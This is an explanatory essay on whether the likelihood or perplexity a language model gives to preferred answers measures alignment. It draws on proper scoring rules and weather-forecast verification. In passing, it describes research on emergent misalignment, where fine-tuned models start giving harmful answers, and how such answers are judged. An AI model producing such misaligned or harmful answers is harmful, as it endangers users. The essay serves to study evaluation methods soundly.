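# Does the likelihood of preferred text measure whether a language model is aligned?

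## Likelihood, perplexity and preferred answers

A language model is a computer program that assigns a probability to everything that could come next in a text. Developers train such models further to turn them into assistants, and then need to know whether the assistants behave as intended, which is the practical side of alignment. One easy test is to collect answers that people approve of and measure how much probability the model gives them. Developers hope that a model that gives good answers high probability will also write good answers. Whether it will depends on exactly what this probability measures, which takes some definitions to explain.

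### From next tokens to perplexity

Language models work on tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model outputs a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and these probabilities add up to 1. Serrano, Brumbaugh and Smith (2023), in *Language Models*, a guide for lay readers, stress that this distribution is the model's actual output. Software then picks the token to display, either by drawing one at random from the distribution or by taking the most probable one. In practice no token gets a probability of exactly 0, so every possible answer, however bad, has some probability.

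The distribution covers one token at a time. To get the probability of a whole answer, one multiplies the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the earlier ones in place. This is the chain rule. For a prompt x and an answer y of three tokens it reads:

P(y | x) = P(y₁ | x) × P(y₂ | x, y₁) × P(y₃ | x, y₁, y₂)

*The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) points out that this product is the probability of an exact, token-by-token match. An answer with the same meaning but different wording is a different string, with its own probability.

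Products of many numbers below 1 soon become tiny, so practitioners take logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The *log-likelihood* of an answer is the natural logarithm of its probability, in units called nats. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more probable the answer. Flipping the sign and dividing by the number of tokens gives the average loss per token, the same quantity that ordinary language-model training pushes down. *Perplexity* is the exponential of that average. Suppose the three tokens of an answer get probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.8:

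| | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.5 | 0.693 |
| Second token | 0.25 | 1.386 |
| Third token | 0.8 | 0.223 |
| Whole answer | 0.1 | 2.303 |

The average loss is 2.303 / 3 = 0.768 nats, and the perplexity is e^0.768, or 2.15. A model that chose among 2.15 equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. The lowest possible perplexity is 1, which occurs when the model gives every token in the text probability 1. Serrano and colleagues describe perplexity as a measure of the model's "surprise" and warn that it depends heavily on the test text. Perplexity is lower on text that resembles the training data, and can be close to 1 on text that was in the training data.

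The perplexity of a collection of answers also depends on how they are averaged. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's evaluation toolkit, offers two averages, which UK AISI's *Perplexity* page describes. One weights every token equally, so long answers count for more, and the other weights every answer equally. For the three-token answer above and a thirty-token answer of perplexity 4, the first average is 3.78 and the second is 2.94.

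Researchers also often use perplexity to check fluency, by computing the perplexity of one model's text under another model. *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026) did this with OLMo2-13B and found the check unreliable. A continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities. In the test of alignment, by contrast, the model under test scores text that was fixed in advance.

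### Teacher forcing and free generation

To score a fixed answer, the software gives the model the prompt and the answer's earlier tokens, records the probability the model assigns to the answer's next token, and repeats this for each token. This is called *teacher forcing*, a term from training, which uses the same procedure. *Supervised Fine-Tuning Needs to Unlock the Potential of Token Priority* (2026) describes it as a deceptive "comfort zone" because however wrong the model's prediction is at one position, the input at the next position is still the true text. In *free generation*, each token the model produces is added to the input, so the model continues from its own text, including any mistakes.

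Small error rates can add up over a long answer. In the standard version of this argument, which Bachmann and Nagarajan set out, a model has a 0.01 chance of departing from the correct answer at each token, and the chance that it has done so by the 200th token is more than 0.86. The calculation assumes that there is only one correct answer, so it overestimates the risk of error for most everyday questions, where a different word usually does no harm.

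A more telling example is the paper's own task of finding a path through a graph in which several arms run out from a centre. The model gets the list of connections and a goal at the end of one arm, and has to write out the path from the centre to the goal. Only the first step is hard, because once the model has been given the correct first node, it can copy each later node from the list. A Transformer and a newer architecture called Mamba, both trained with teacher forcing, failed at this easy task. Such a failure can have little effect on perplexity. With two arms of five nodes each, a model that guesses the first step at random and copies perfectly afterwards goes down the wrong arm half the time in free generation. Yet under teacher forcing the correct path has a perplexity of 1.15, close to the minimum of 1. The probability of the whole path, 0.5, does show the problem, but perplexity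 averages over the tokens, and four of the five are easy.

### How a text predictor becomes an assistant

A *base model* has been trained only to predict the next token in a very large body of text, so it continues documents. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) illustrates this with the prompt "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large base model from Meta, named George W. Bush and then continued with a jumble of unrelated dates and fragments of web pages. Tülu 3 405B, which had been through the later stages of training, named Bush, gave the dates of his two terms and stopped.

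The first of those stages is *supervised fine-tuning*. Developers assemble example answers in a question-and-answer format and continue training the model on these alone, which raises the likelihood it assigns to them. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (2026) points out that training a model to imitate examples works equally well whatever their purpose, whether they are useful tutorials or phishing emails.

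The next stage, *preference tuning*, uses judgements of which of two or more answers is better. In the classic method, developers first train a *reward model*, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model adapted to output a single number for the quality of an answer. The assistant then writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes answers like the high-scoring ones more probable. A popular shortcut, Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), skips the reward model and directly adjusts the likelihoods of the better and worse answers. According to Lambert, supervised fine-tuning makes specific text more likely one token at a time, while preference tuning works on whole answers and also shows the model what to avoid. Many recent models go through a further round of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics.

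### Where preferred answers come from

The test needs a fixed set of approved answers, which come from four main sources. People write some of them. Supervised fine-tuning data consist of prompts paired with completions that are "typically" human-written, according to the survey *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024), and developers can hold back some of these data for testing.

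Preferred answers can also come from preference data, where each record holds a prompt, a chosen answer and a rejected one. In a toy example from Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* documentation, the prompt is "The sky is", the chosen answer is "blue" and the rejected answer is "green". In real data, "chosen" means only that an answer was judged better than the rejected one, so it may still be poor.

Expert references are meant to set a higher standard. *OPERA* (2026), a method for training models on open-ended writing, uses a fixed expert answer to each prompt as its reference. Finally, models can both write the answers and judge them. Lyngkhoi, Chawla and colleagues (2026), who built a wealth-management assistant to demonstrate their AlignTune toolkit, set aside 2,000 customer queries, had their own fine-tuned model write two answers to each, and used GPT-5 to choose the better one.

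The likelihood of "preferred answers" thus measures something different in each collection. In the wealth-management case, the chosen text is in the model's own words, so it should be probable from the start, but an expert's prose has no such advantage. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, allows the preference to come from a population of annotators, an expert rule system, a stronger model or a reward model, and concludes that alignment in this sense is always relative to the source. Li also says that agreement with such a reference is not a complete measure of alignment.

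### What "aligned" has to mean

In a test of an assistant, whether the model is "aligned" depends on how often, and how badly, its own answers in use depart from what its developers and users want. Lyngkhoi and colleagues use the word in much this way when they call raw pre-trained models "misaligned" with helpfulness, safety, domain constraints or product requirements.

The definition covers both how often a model departs from what people want and how seriously. One assistant might be long-winded in a tenth of its answers, while another might be excellent except that it helps someone make a poison once in a hundred thousand conversations. The second fails far less often, but its failures are far more serious. The definition also refers to answers that the model itself writes to prompts from real users, whereas a likelihood score is computed under teacher forcing on answers that somebody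 else selected. The score can still be good evidence about behaviour, but this needs to be shown by an argument or an experiment.

### The case for the measure

Scoring an existing answer is faster than generating one, because the model can process the whole answer in a single pass instead of taking a step for every new token. NVIDIA's *Evaluate LLMs Using Log-Probabilities* describes joining the question and answer into one text, then adding up the log-probabilities of only the answer's tokens. The model doesn't have to follow instructions or keep to an output format, so the method is especially useful for base models. It also avoids the expense of a judge and the need to correct for the judge's taste, since nobody has to read the output.

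The score is also repeatable. Lambert notes that log-probabilities stay the same from run to run, apart from minor numerical differences, while sampling adds randomness. *MixDPO* (2026), a paper on preference tuning, cites repeatability as its reason for using log-probabilities. Its main metric is a win rate, the share of prompts on which GPT-4-Turbo prefers the tuned model's answer to a baseline's. The win rate varies with the evaluator and with how the answers are generated, so the paper adds the difference in log-probability between preferred and dispreferred answers as a "deterministic assessment of alignment". The computation is deterministic, but the test set was a random draw of 425 examples, and another draw would have given a somewhat different figure.

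Perplexity is a stable measure and can pick up differences that judges miss. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) sorted training examples by several quality metrics, fine-tuned models on the resulting groups, and tracked both perplexity on validation text and a model judge's scores. For one model, Qwen3.5-9B-Base, the confidence intervals on perplexity were too small to see on the graph, while those on the judge's scores overlapped heavily. In one case the two measures agreed. The top group on a metric called response ratio had clearly lower perplexity, and its judge scores rose shortly into training. This agreement is mildly encouraging, but a large fixed text should give tight intervals on perplexity whether or not lower perplexity goes with better answers.

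Some researchers go further and treat the likelihood as the quality they want to improve. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) states that a lower average loss on reference answers "indicates stronger instruction-following ability". *OPERA* offers evidence for a related claim. It generated eight reasoning traces for each of 50 writing prompts, measured how probable each trace made the expert's answer, and compared the results with quality scores from GPT-4o. It reports a high correlation and, on that basis, uses the likelihood as a reward in training. But the experiment compares a model's traces, so it doesn't establish that likelihood can identify which of two models behaves better.

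The measure requires access to the model's probabilities. NVIDIA specifies a server that returns log-probabilities for both the text it receives and the text it writes, and rules out chat endpoints for this purpose. Outsiders cannot use the measure on a service that returns only finished answers.

Where that access exists, software commonly includes the measure. Inspect has a scorer that computes it over only the answer tokens, and AlignTune lists perplexity among its built-in metrics, with a worked example on held-out conversations. Hugging Face's software also logs the average log-probability of the chosen answers and of the rejected ones during DPO training. The sample log in Thinking Machines' *DPO guide* shows a test loss of 1.87 next to the accuracy and the margin, so anyone who follows a run sees the loss rise or fall and has to interpret it.

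### Three families of measure

Likelihood-based measures score existing text. Measures of *sampled behaviour* let the model write and then apply a fixed rule, such as whether the final answer matches the key or the code passes its tests. Measures of *judged behaviour* also let the model write, but a person or another model grades the answer. The evaluation harness documented in EleutherAI's *lm base class* has separate functions for computing the log-probability of a given string and for generating a new one. According to Lambert, likelihood scoring is more common just after pretraining, and checking generated answers is standard after later training stages.

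Careful studies often use more than one family of measures. *Tangent Space Fine-Tuning for Directional Preference Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) checks "without generation" how often the preferred answer is the more likely of a pair, and separately has a reward model grade answers that the tuned model writes. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) studies models that start to behave badly in general after fine-tuning on narrow data. It first measures how far fine-tuning has shifted likelihood towards a fixed misaligned answer and away from a fixed aligned one. It then samples answers of up to 600 tokens and has a judge grade each for alignment and coherence, presumably on a scale of 100. An answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and at least 70 for coherence, so gibberish is not counted. The paper adds this second evaluation because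 the likelihood measure "does not directly estimate generated misalignment".

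## What a proper scoring rule guarantees

Thinking of a language model as a forecaster makes it easier to see what a likelihood score estimates. A weather service announces a probability of rain, and the next day shows whether it rains. Similarly, a language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt, and the collection of preferred answers shows which one somebody wrote. Statisticians have a well-developed theory of grading such forecasts, and perplexity is one of the grades it covers.

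The theory of proper scoring rules grew out of weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability* (1950), Brier, of the US Weather Bureau, wrote that checking forecasts had been controversial for more than half a century. He thought one of the main difficulties was that people could not agree on a scale for how good a forecast was.

### Scores that make honesty the best policy

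A *scoring rule* is a formula that takes a probability forecast and the actual outcome and returns a number. Here the number is a penalty, so lower is better. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) uses the same convention, while *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* (Gneiting and Raftery, 2005) uses the opposite sign.

Suppose a forecaster believes that outcomes follow a distribution p and announces a distribution q. Her expected penalty is the average penalty for q, with each outcome weighted by its probability under p. The rule is *proper* if no announcement has a lower expected penalty than the honest one, q = p. It is *strictly proper* if every other announcement has a higher expected penalty.

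The *Brier score* and the *log score*, both from the early 1950s, are strictly proper scoring rules. For an event that either happens or does not, the Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast probability q and the outcome, which is (1 − q)² if the event happens and q² if it does not. The log score, which the statistician I. J. Good proposed in 1952, is −ln q(y), where q(y) is the probability the forecast gave to the outcome y that occurred. For a text, the log score is the negative log-likelihood.

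Suppose the true probability of rain is 0.7. The expected results for four possible announcements are:

| Announced probability of rain | Expected log score | Expected Brier score | Expected probability of what happens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.61 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| 0.9 | 0.76 | 0.25 | 0.66 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The log score and the Brier score are both lowest for the honest forecast of 0.7. The last column instead averages the probabilities given to the outcomes that occurred, without taking logarithms, and higher is better. Forecasting rain with certainty then scores best, even though it stays dry three days in ten. Bröcker and Smith call this the naive linear score and use it as their example of an improper rule. Averaging the raw probabilities of preferred answers has the same problem, and could rank an overconfident model above an accurate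 one.

A short proof shows that the log score is strictly proper. It needs one fact about logarithms: ln t is never more than t − 1, and equals it only at t = 1. The extra penalty for announcing q instead of p, summed over the outcomes that p allows, is

Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y)) = −Σ p(y) ln(q(y) / p(y)) ≥ −Σ p(y) (q(y) / p(y) − 1) = 1 − Σ q(y) ≥ 0

The last step holds because the probabilities in q cannot add up to more than 1. The extra penalty is zero only if q(y) equals p(y) for every outcome y with p(y) > 0. Those probabilities already add up to 1, so q must assign zero to every other outcome, which makes q and p the same distribution.

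### The loss as entropy plus divergence

The extra penalty in the proof is the *KL divergence* from p to q. Adding it to the penalty for an honest forecast gives the total:

expected log score = −Σ p(y) ln p(y) + Σ p(y) ln(p(y) / q(y))

The first sum is the *entropy* of p, which measures how varied the outcomes are. Even a forecaster who knows p exactly can't get an expected loss below it. In the rain example, the entropy is 0.61 nats, and announcing 0.9 adds another 0.15. *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules* (Dawid and Musio, 2014) shows that every proper score splits in this way. For the Brier score of a yes-or-no event, the two parts are p(1 − p) and (p − q)², here 0.21 and 0.04.

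For text, let p(y | x) be the probability that the people who supplied the preferred answers would write y in response to the prompt x, and let q(y | x) be the model's probability of y. The model's expected loss on a preferred answer is the entropy of p plus the KL divergence from p to q. Perplexity is a rescaling of this loss, so it depends on both how close the model's distribution is to the writers' and the entropy of the writers' answers, which is unknown.

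A model gets the best possible score on this test by imitating the writers perfectly, but a perfect imitator may not be the most useful assistant. Suppose seven in ten writers answer a question with a clear explanation and the other three with an acceptable but clumsy one. A model that gives the clear explanation a probability of 0.9 and the clumsy one 0.1 would probably please users more than a model that reproduces the 70–30 split, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.76 nats against 0.61.

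The absolute value of the expected loss is hard to interpret because the entropy is unknown. Estimating the entropy would require many independent answers to the same prompt from the same writers, and a typical collection has one or two. Since the divergence is never negative, any model's expected loss is an upper limit on the entropy, but it gives no useful lower limit. For example, a bank's support staff might answer largely from templates, with an entropy of 20 nats per answer, while a group of essayists has an entropy of 150. A model with a divergence of 40 nats from the bank staff and 10 from the essayists would have an expected loss of 60 nats on the bank's answers and 160 on the essays. Comparing the losses would suggest that the model writes more like the bank staff, when it is much closer to the essayists.

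Two models tested on the same answers are easier to compare, because the entropy is the same for both and cancels out. If one model averages 240 nats per answer and another 250, the estimated divergence of the first is 10 nats smaller. The divergences could be 5 and 15, or 105 and 115, and we can't tell which from the losses. The estimate also has sampling error, since the identity is about averages over everything the writers might have written. If the models split text into tokens differently, the total loss on each answer should be compared instead of perplexity, which divides by different token counts.

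Weather forecasters have the same difficulty, since some places and seasons are easier to predict than others. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores can be compared directly only if they cover exactly the same set of situations. Meteorologists often try to correct for this with a *skill score*, which is 0 for a simple reference forecast, such as the historical average for the date, and 1 for an ideal forecast. The ideal forecast is usually one that predicts with certainty whatever then happened. For text this would be a perplexity of 1, which no model can achieve on new answers if the writers could reasonably have written something else. Gneiting and Raftery add that skill scores are generally improper, even when they are computed from proper scores.

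The KL divergence is also not a distance in the ordinary sense, because it can change when the two distributions swap places. If the truth is 0.7 and the forecast 0.9, the divergence is 0.154 nats, but if the truth is 0.9 and the forecast 0.7, it is 0.116. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that the divergences of proper scores in general are not distances either. Bröcker and Smith raise the more basic point that propriety does not require a "true" distribution to exist. It only ensures that a forecast has the best expected score whenever the outcomes do come from it. To speak of the writers' distribution, we have to assume that the prompts and writers are a fair sample of some stable population. This seems reasonable for a large pool of annotators with fixed instructions, but less so for a dataset that several teams put together over a year.

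One common way of computing perplexity loses the guarantee because it divides each answer's loss by the answer's length before averaging across answers. Short answers then count for more than their frequency justifies. If the writers give a one-token answer half the time and a three-token answer the other half, the model with the best expected score gives the short answer a probability of 0.75 instead of 0.5. Giving every token equal weight avoids this problem, because the total loss is divided by the same number for all models that split the text into the same tokens, so their ranking doesn't change.

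### Why the log score ignores everything but the answer

The log score of an answer depends only on the probability assigned to that answer. Statisticians call such a score *local*. The Brier score is not local when there are more than two outcomes, because it adds up squared gaps for all of them, including those that did not occur.

The log score is essentially the only proper score with this property. Gneiting and Raftery credit the result for continuous quantities, such as temperature, to Bernardo's *Expected Information as Expected Utility* (1979). He showed that, under some regularity conditions, every proper local score is a multiple of the logarithm plus a term that does not depend on the forecast. Shuford, Albert and Massengill had proved a similar theorem for discrete outcomes in 1966, assuming that the score is a differentiable function of the probability. McCutcheon's *In favor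 of logarithmic scoring* (2019) showed that this assumption is unnecessary.

With the assumption, the argument is short. Let f(q) be the penalty when the outcome that occurs had a forecast probability of q. With three outcomes, the expected penalty is

p₁f(q₁) + p₂f(q₂) + p₃f(q₃)

If honesty is optimal, then shifting a tiny amount of probability from one outcome to another at q = p must not change the expected score to first order. This requires p₁f′(p₁) = p₂f′(p₂), whatever the two probabilities are. So x f′(x) is constant, and f(x) must be a multiple of ln x plus a constant. With only two outcomes, p₂ is always 1 − p₁, so the condition is weaker and the Brier score satisfies it too.

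Researchers disagree about whether locality is desirable. McCutcheon defends it with an experiment in which someone tosses a coin and rolls a die only if the coin lands tails. Amy and Beatrice both give heads a probability of 0.7. Amy gives 0.1 to tails followed by a six and 0.2 to tails followed by another number, while Beatrice gives 0.15 to each. The coin lands heads. Their log scores are identical, but Amy's Brier score is 0.140 and Beatrice's is 0.135, where lower is better. Amy does worse because of her opinion about a die that nobody rolled, which McCutcheon considers indefensible.

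Gneiting and Raftery report that atmospheric scientists have argued for giving forecasters credit for near misses. If the temperature turns out to be 20 degrees, a forecaster who expected 21 deserves more credit than one who expected 35. A local score, which depends only on the probability given to the actual outcome, may give neither of them any. Similarly, if a language model puts most of its probability on a good paraphrase of the preferred answer, the log score gives it no credit for the paraphrase. The score also doesn't depend on whether the rest of the probability is on harmless rewordings or on dangerous advice.

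For whole answers, though, there is little practical choice of scoring rule. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the number of possible 200-token texts has about 900 digits, and a Brier score for the whole answer would need the probability of every one of them. Shao, Meng and colleagues (2024), in *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, avoid this by scoring each token separately, so that the sum runs over the vocabulary instead of over all texts. This method is still strictly proper, because a model that gets every next-token distribution right also gets the distribution of whole answers right. They fine-tuned Meta's language models LLaMA-7B and LLaMA-13B with the Brier score and one other strictly proper rule in place of the usual loss, and found that this change alone could substantially improve the generated text. Convenience is therefore a large part of why language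 modelling almost always uses the log score.

The log score is also very sensitive to small probabilities. The economist Reinhard Selten objected in 1998 that there is seldom a good reason to call something a one-in-100,000 event instead of a one-in-10-billion event, yet the choice can decide which of two theories scores better. McCutcheon replies that the penalties are manageable in practice, since the penalty for even a one-in-a-trillion outcome is only about 40 bits, or 28 nats. That is true of a single forecast, but Selten's objection still partly applies to perplexity. Lowering the probability of one token from one in 100,000 to one in 10 billion adds 11.5 nats to the total loss, which raises the perplexity of a 100-token answer by about 12 per cent.

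### Quality, value and alignment

Strict propriety guarantees that the true distribution has the best expected score, but it doesn't settle how to rank two forecasts that are both wrong. Waghmare and Ziegel note that different proper scores can rank imperfect forecasters differently, even with unlimited data. For an event with a probability of 0.05, the Brier score favours a forecast of 0.001 over one of 0.15, because 0.001 is nearer in absolute terms. The log score favours 0.15, because it heavily penalises a forecast near zero when the event happens. No language model matches its writers exactly, so comparing two models by perplexity always means comparing imperfect forecasters.

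Which of two imperfect forecasts is better depends on what they are for. *What is a good forecast?* (Murphy, 1993) distinguishes three kinds of goodness. *Consistency* is the match between a forecast and the forecaster's own judgement, *quality* is the match between forecasts and what happened, and *value* is the benefit people get from using forecasts to make decisions. Under a proper scoring rule, forecasters can expect their best score when they are consistent, and the average score over many forecasts measures quality.

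A forecast's quality often differs from its value to users. A forecast verification guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather and climate research centre, gives the example of forecasting clear skies over the Sahara in the dry season, which is nearly always right but of little use. A forecast of isolated thunderstorms that gets the region right but the exact locations wrong scores badly on most standard measures, yet it can be very valuable to someone preparing a public warning. The guide also accepts that deliberately forecasting fog too often may be justified at airports, where missing a fog is expensive.

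A simple model of decisions shows how a better score can go with a worse result. Richardson, in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts*, describes its use at the European weather centre ECMWF. A user can pay a cost C for protection against bad weather, or go without and suffer a loss L if the bad weather comes. The user does best to pay whenever the probability of bad weather is above C/L. Suppose that protection costs 1, the unprotected loss is 10, and the true probability is 0.12. The threshold is 0.1, so the user should pay. Two forecasters announce 0.09 and 0.30:

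| | Forecast of 0.09 | Forecast of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected log score | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| What the user does | Goes unprotected | Pays for protection |
| User's expected loss | 1.2 | 1.0 |

The forecast of 0.09 is much closer to the truth and has better log and Brier scores, but it falls just on the wrong side of this user's threshold. The forecast of 0.30 is far too high but happens to lead to the right decision.

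The forecast of 0.09 misleads only users with thresholds between 0.09 and 0.12, while the forecast of 0.30 misleads everyone with a threshold between 0.12 and 0.30, who would buy protection they don't need. Proper scores average over users with different thresholds. The Brier score weights all thresholds equally, and the log score, as Gneiting and Raftery show, gives more weight to those near 0 and 1. The forecast of 0.09 therefore serves a broad mix of users better, although it serves the user in the example worse.

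One can also build a score for a single user. Dawid and Musio show that almost any decision problem yields a proper score if the penalty is the user's loss from acting on the forecast. In the example, every forecast above 0.1 would get the same penalty, because they all lead the user to pay. The score would be proper but not strictly proper, and it would rank 0.30 above 0.09. But building such a score requires knowing the user's options and the loss from each mistake.

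Alignment most resembles value among Murphy's three kinds of goodness, because it depends on the consequences of the model's own answers, including the rare ones that do severe harm. A likelihood test measures quality, which is the fit between the model's probabilities and the answers that people wrote. Consistency is hardly at issue in such a test, because the software reads the probabilities directly from the model and there is no separate judgement from which they could differ.

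The user of a weather forecast sees the probability and decides what to do, whereas the user of an assistant usually sees only the answer that the software has picked from the distribution. If developers switch from drawing each token at random from the distribution to always picking the most probable one, users may get quite different answers, some better and some worse, but the perplexity of the preferred answers stays the same.

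## What changes when only good answers are scored

The theory of proper scoring rules relies on every outcome being scored, as when a weather service is scored on both wet and dry days. Many collections of preferred answers include only some of the outcomes, because someone read what people or models had written, kept the answers they liked and discarded the rest. Forecasters have argued about the effects of such selection since the 1880s.

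### Finley's tornadoes

In March 1884 Sergeant John Finley of the US Army Signal Corps began to forecast, usually twice a day, whether conditions in each of 18 districts of the central and eastern United States favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, gives the results for the first three months:

| | Tornado observed | No tornado observed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finley forecast a tornado | 28 | 72 | 100 |
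| Finley forecast no tornado | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

Finley counted the forecasts that came true, 28 + 2,680 out of 2,803, or 96.6 per cent. Two months after he published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that a forecaster who always said "no tornado" would have been right 98.2 per cent of the time. Finley had treated the two forecasts as equally difficult, although tornadoes were very rare.

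Counting only the 51 occasions with a tornado looks like a natural correction, since those are the ones people care about. But it favours a different useless forecaster:

| | Correct on all 2,803 occasions | Correct on the 51 with a tornado |
|---|---|---|
| Finley | 96.6% | 54.9% |
| Always "no tornado" | 98.2% | 0% |
| Always "tornado" | 1.8% | 100% |

The forecaster who always says "tornado" would have raised 2,752 false alarms, all on occasions that the correction leaves out. The logician C. S. Peirce proposed a better measure in November 1884. He took the share of tornadoes that Finley forecast, 0.549, and subtracted the share of occasions without a tornado on which Finley gave a false alarm, 0.026. Finley scores 0.523, while always forecasting "tornado" or always forecasting "no tornado" scores 0. Calculating Peirce's measure requires a record of the occasions without a tornado.

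### Sorting by forecast and sorting by outcome

Murphy and Winkler (1987), in *A general framework for forecast verification*, start from the joint distribution of forecasts and outcomes, which gives the frequency of every combination, as Finley's table does. They split it in two ways:

P(forecast, outcome) = P(forecast) × P(outcome | forecast)

P(forecast, outcome) = P(outcome) × P(forecast | outcome)

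The first, the *calibration-refinement factorization*, sorts the cases by forecast, and the second, the *likelihood-base rate factorization*, sorts them by outcome. For Finley's correct tornado forecasts, the first gives 100/2,803 × 28/100 and the second gives 51/2,803 × 28/51. Both equal 28/2,803.

*Use of the "Odds Ratio" for Diagnosing Forecast Skill* (Stephenson, 2000) shows that, given the full table, Bayes' theorem converts either version into the other. From the tornado column alone, one can calculate that Finley forecast 55 per cent of the tornadoes, but not that a tornado followed only 28 per cent of his warnings.

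Sorting forecasts by outcome can make a forecaster look bad even when her probabilities are accurate. Suppose she gives an 80 per cent chance of rain on half of all days and 20 per cent on the other half, and it rains on 80 per cent of the first group and 20 per cent of the second. If we sort the days by outcome, her average forecast was 68 per cent on the rainy days and 32 per cent on the dry ones. She appears underconfident about both rain and dry weather, although no one with her information could have done better.

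Tichy (2023), in *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma*, explains this with supermarket sales. Expected sales of any item are above zero, so even the best possible forecast would be too high for every item that sold nothing that day. A probability forecast is a claim about what will happen given what the forecaster knows at the time, so the fair check is to group the cases that had the same forecast and see what happened.

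### The forecaster's dilemma

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) describes forecasters whose work the public examines only after a disaster. If nobody checks the forecasts for quiet days, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

They demonstrate this with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a signal, which forecasters can see, and noise, which they cannot. Both are normally distributed around zero, the signal with a variance of 1/3 and the noise with a variance of 2/3. The "perfect" forecaster announces the correct distribution, centred on the signal. The "extremist" sees the same signal but always adds 2.5 to it. An "unconditional" forecaster ignores the signal and announces the long-run distribution of outcomes every time. The average log scores over 10,000 outcomes, where lower is better, were:

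| | All outcomes | Top 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 1.22 | 2.30 |
| Unconditional | 1.42 | 3.03 |
| Extremist | 5.90 | 1.88 |

The extremist is by far the worst forecaster overall but the best on the highest outcomes. Outcomes in the top 5 per cent average 2.06, but the signal behind them averages only 0.69, and the rest is luck. The perfect forecaster centres its distribution on the signal, so for these outcomes it is 1.37 too low on average. The extremist centres its distribution 2.5 higher, so it is only 1.13 too high. When Lerch and colleagues made the signal strong enough, the perfect forecaster came first on the extreme outcomes too, so the dilemma arises only where outcomes are hard to predict.

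Economic forecasts show the same reversal. Lerch and colleagues compared four models of US growth and inflation on data from 1985 to 2011, using log scores where lower is better. For growth in the current quarter, a model with parameters that change over time averaged 0.83, against 1.04 for a simpler model with fixed parameters. In roughly the weakest tenth of quarters, the simpler model did better, scoring 1.63 against 2.02. For inflation, scoring only the quarters when it was high made all four models seem to predict better four quarters ahead than in the current quarter, which is absurd.

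The theorem behind these reversals comes from work by Gneiting and Ranjan in 2011. Take a proper score S and multiply each penalty by a weight w(y) that depends on the outcome. A weight of 1 for some outcomes and 0 for the others ranks forecasters in the same way as discarding the others. If outcomes follow p and the forecaster announces q, the expected weighted penalty is

Σ p(y) w(y) S(q, y) = W × Σ (p(y) w(y) / W) S(q, y), where W = Σ p(y) w(y)

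The numbers p(y) w(y) / W add up to 1, so they form a probability distribution. The right-hand side is therefore a constant times the ordinary expected penalty for outcomes drawn from this new distribution. Since S is proper, the best announcement is the new distribution itself:

q(y) = p(y) w(y) / W

Weighting the score moves the optimum from the true distribution to the true distribution times the weight, rescaled to add up to 1. Suppose the chance of a tornado is 2 per cent, and reviewers check every forecast that preceded a tornado but only one in ten of the others. The forecaster then scores best by announcing a tornado chance of 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.098), or 17 per cent. If the reviewers check only the forecasts that preceded a tornado, the best chance to announce is 100 per cent.

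### When the shifted optimum is the target

The theorem applies to any collection of preferred answers that somebody filtered from a larger pool. Suppose people on a forum answer a certain question in three ways. Forty per cent give a clear and correct answer, 20 per cent give another correct answer, and 40 per cent give the same piece of bad advice. A moderator keeps only the correct answers, so two-thirds of the collection is the first answer and one-third is the second. One model predicts the forum exactly, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4. A second model gives the three answers 0.66, 0.33 and 0.01. Their average losses in nats are:

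| | All forum answers | Correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Model that predicts the forum | 1.05 | 1.15 |
| Model that imitates the correct answers | 2.23 | 0.65 |

The ranking reverses, as it did for the perfect forecaster and the extremist. Whether this is a fault depends on the purpose of the model. A researcher who wants to know how many people will get bad advice on the forum should use the first model, since the second puts the figure at 1 per cent. A developer who wants a model to answer the question should use the second, because it would give the bad advice 1 per cent of the time instead of 40. The developer wants the shifted optimum, so for that purpose the score on correct answers ranks the models correctly.

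The likelihood of preferred answers is thus a proper score for how well a model imitates people's answers after any selection. A good score is no evidence that the model can predict anything else, such as which mistakes people make or how often. Some tutoring programs have to predict pupils' mistakes, and a test that scores only good answers could rank the program that does this best in last place.

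The target also depends on how the answers were selected, which may differ from what the developer assumes. Suppose a preference dataset consists of random pairs of answers from the forum, and the annotator picks a correct answer over a bad one and otherwise picks at random. Both answers in a pair are bad with probability 0.4 × 0.4, so 16 per cent of the chosen answers give the bad advice. A model with the best possible expected score on these chosen answers would also give it 16 per cent of the time. That is lower than the forum's 40 per cent, but few developers would call the model aligned.

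If experts wrote every answer for the collection and nobody discarded any, there is no weight to consider, and the target is the distribution of answers that such experts write.

### Selecting prompts

Choosing which prompts to include does not change the optimum. A weight that depends only on the prompt multiplies the penalty for every possible answer to that prompt by the same number, so it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to sum to one. Similarly, a meteorologist scored only on her winter forecasts still does best by announcing what she believes.

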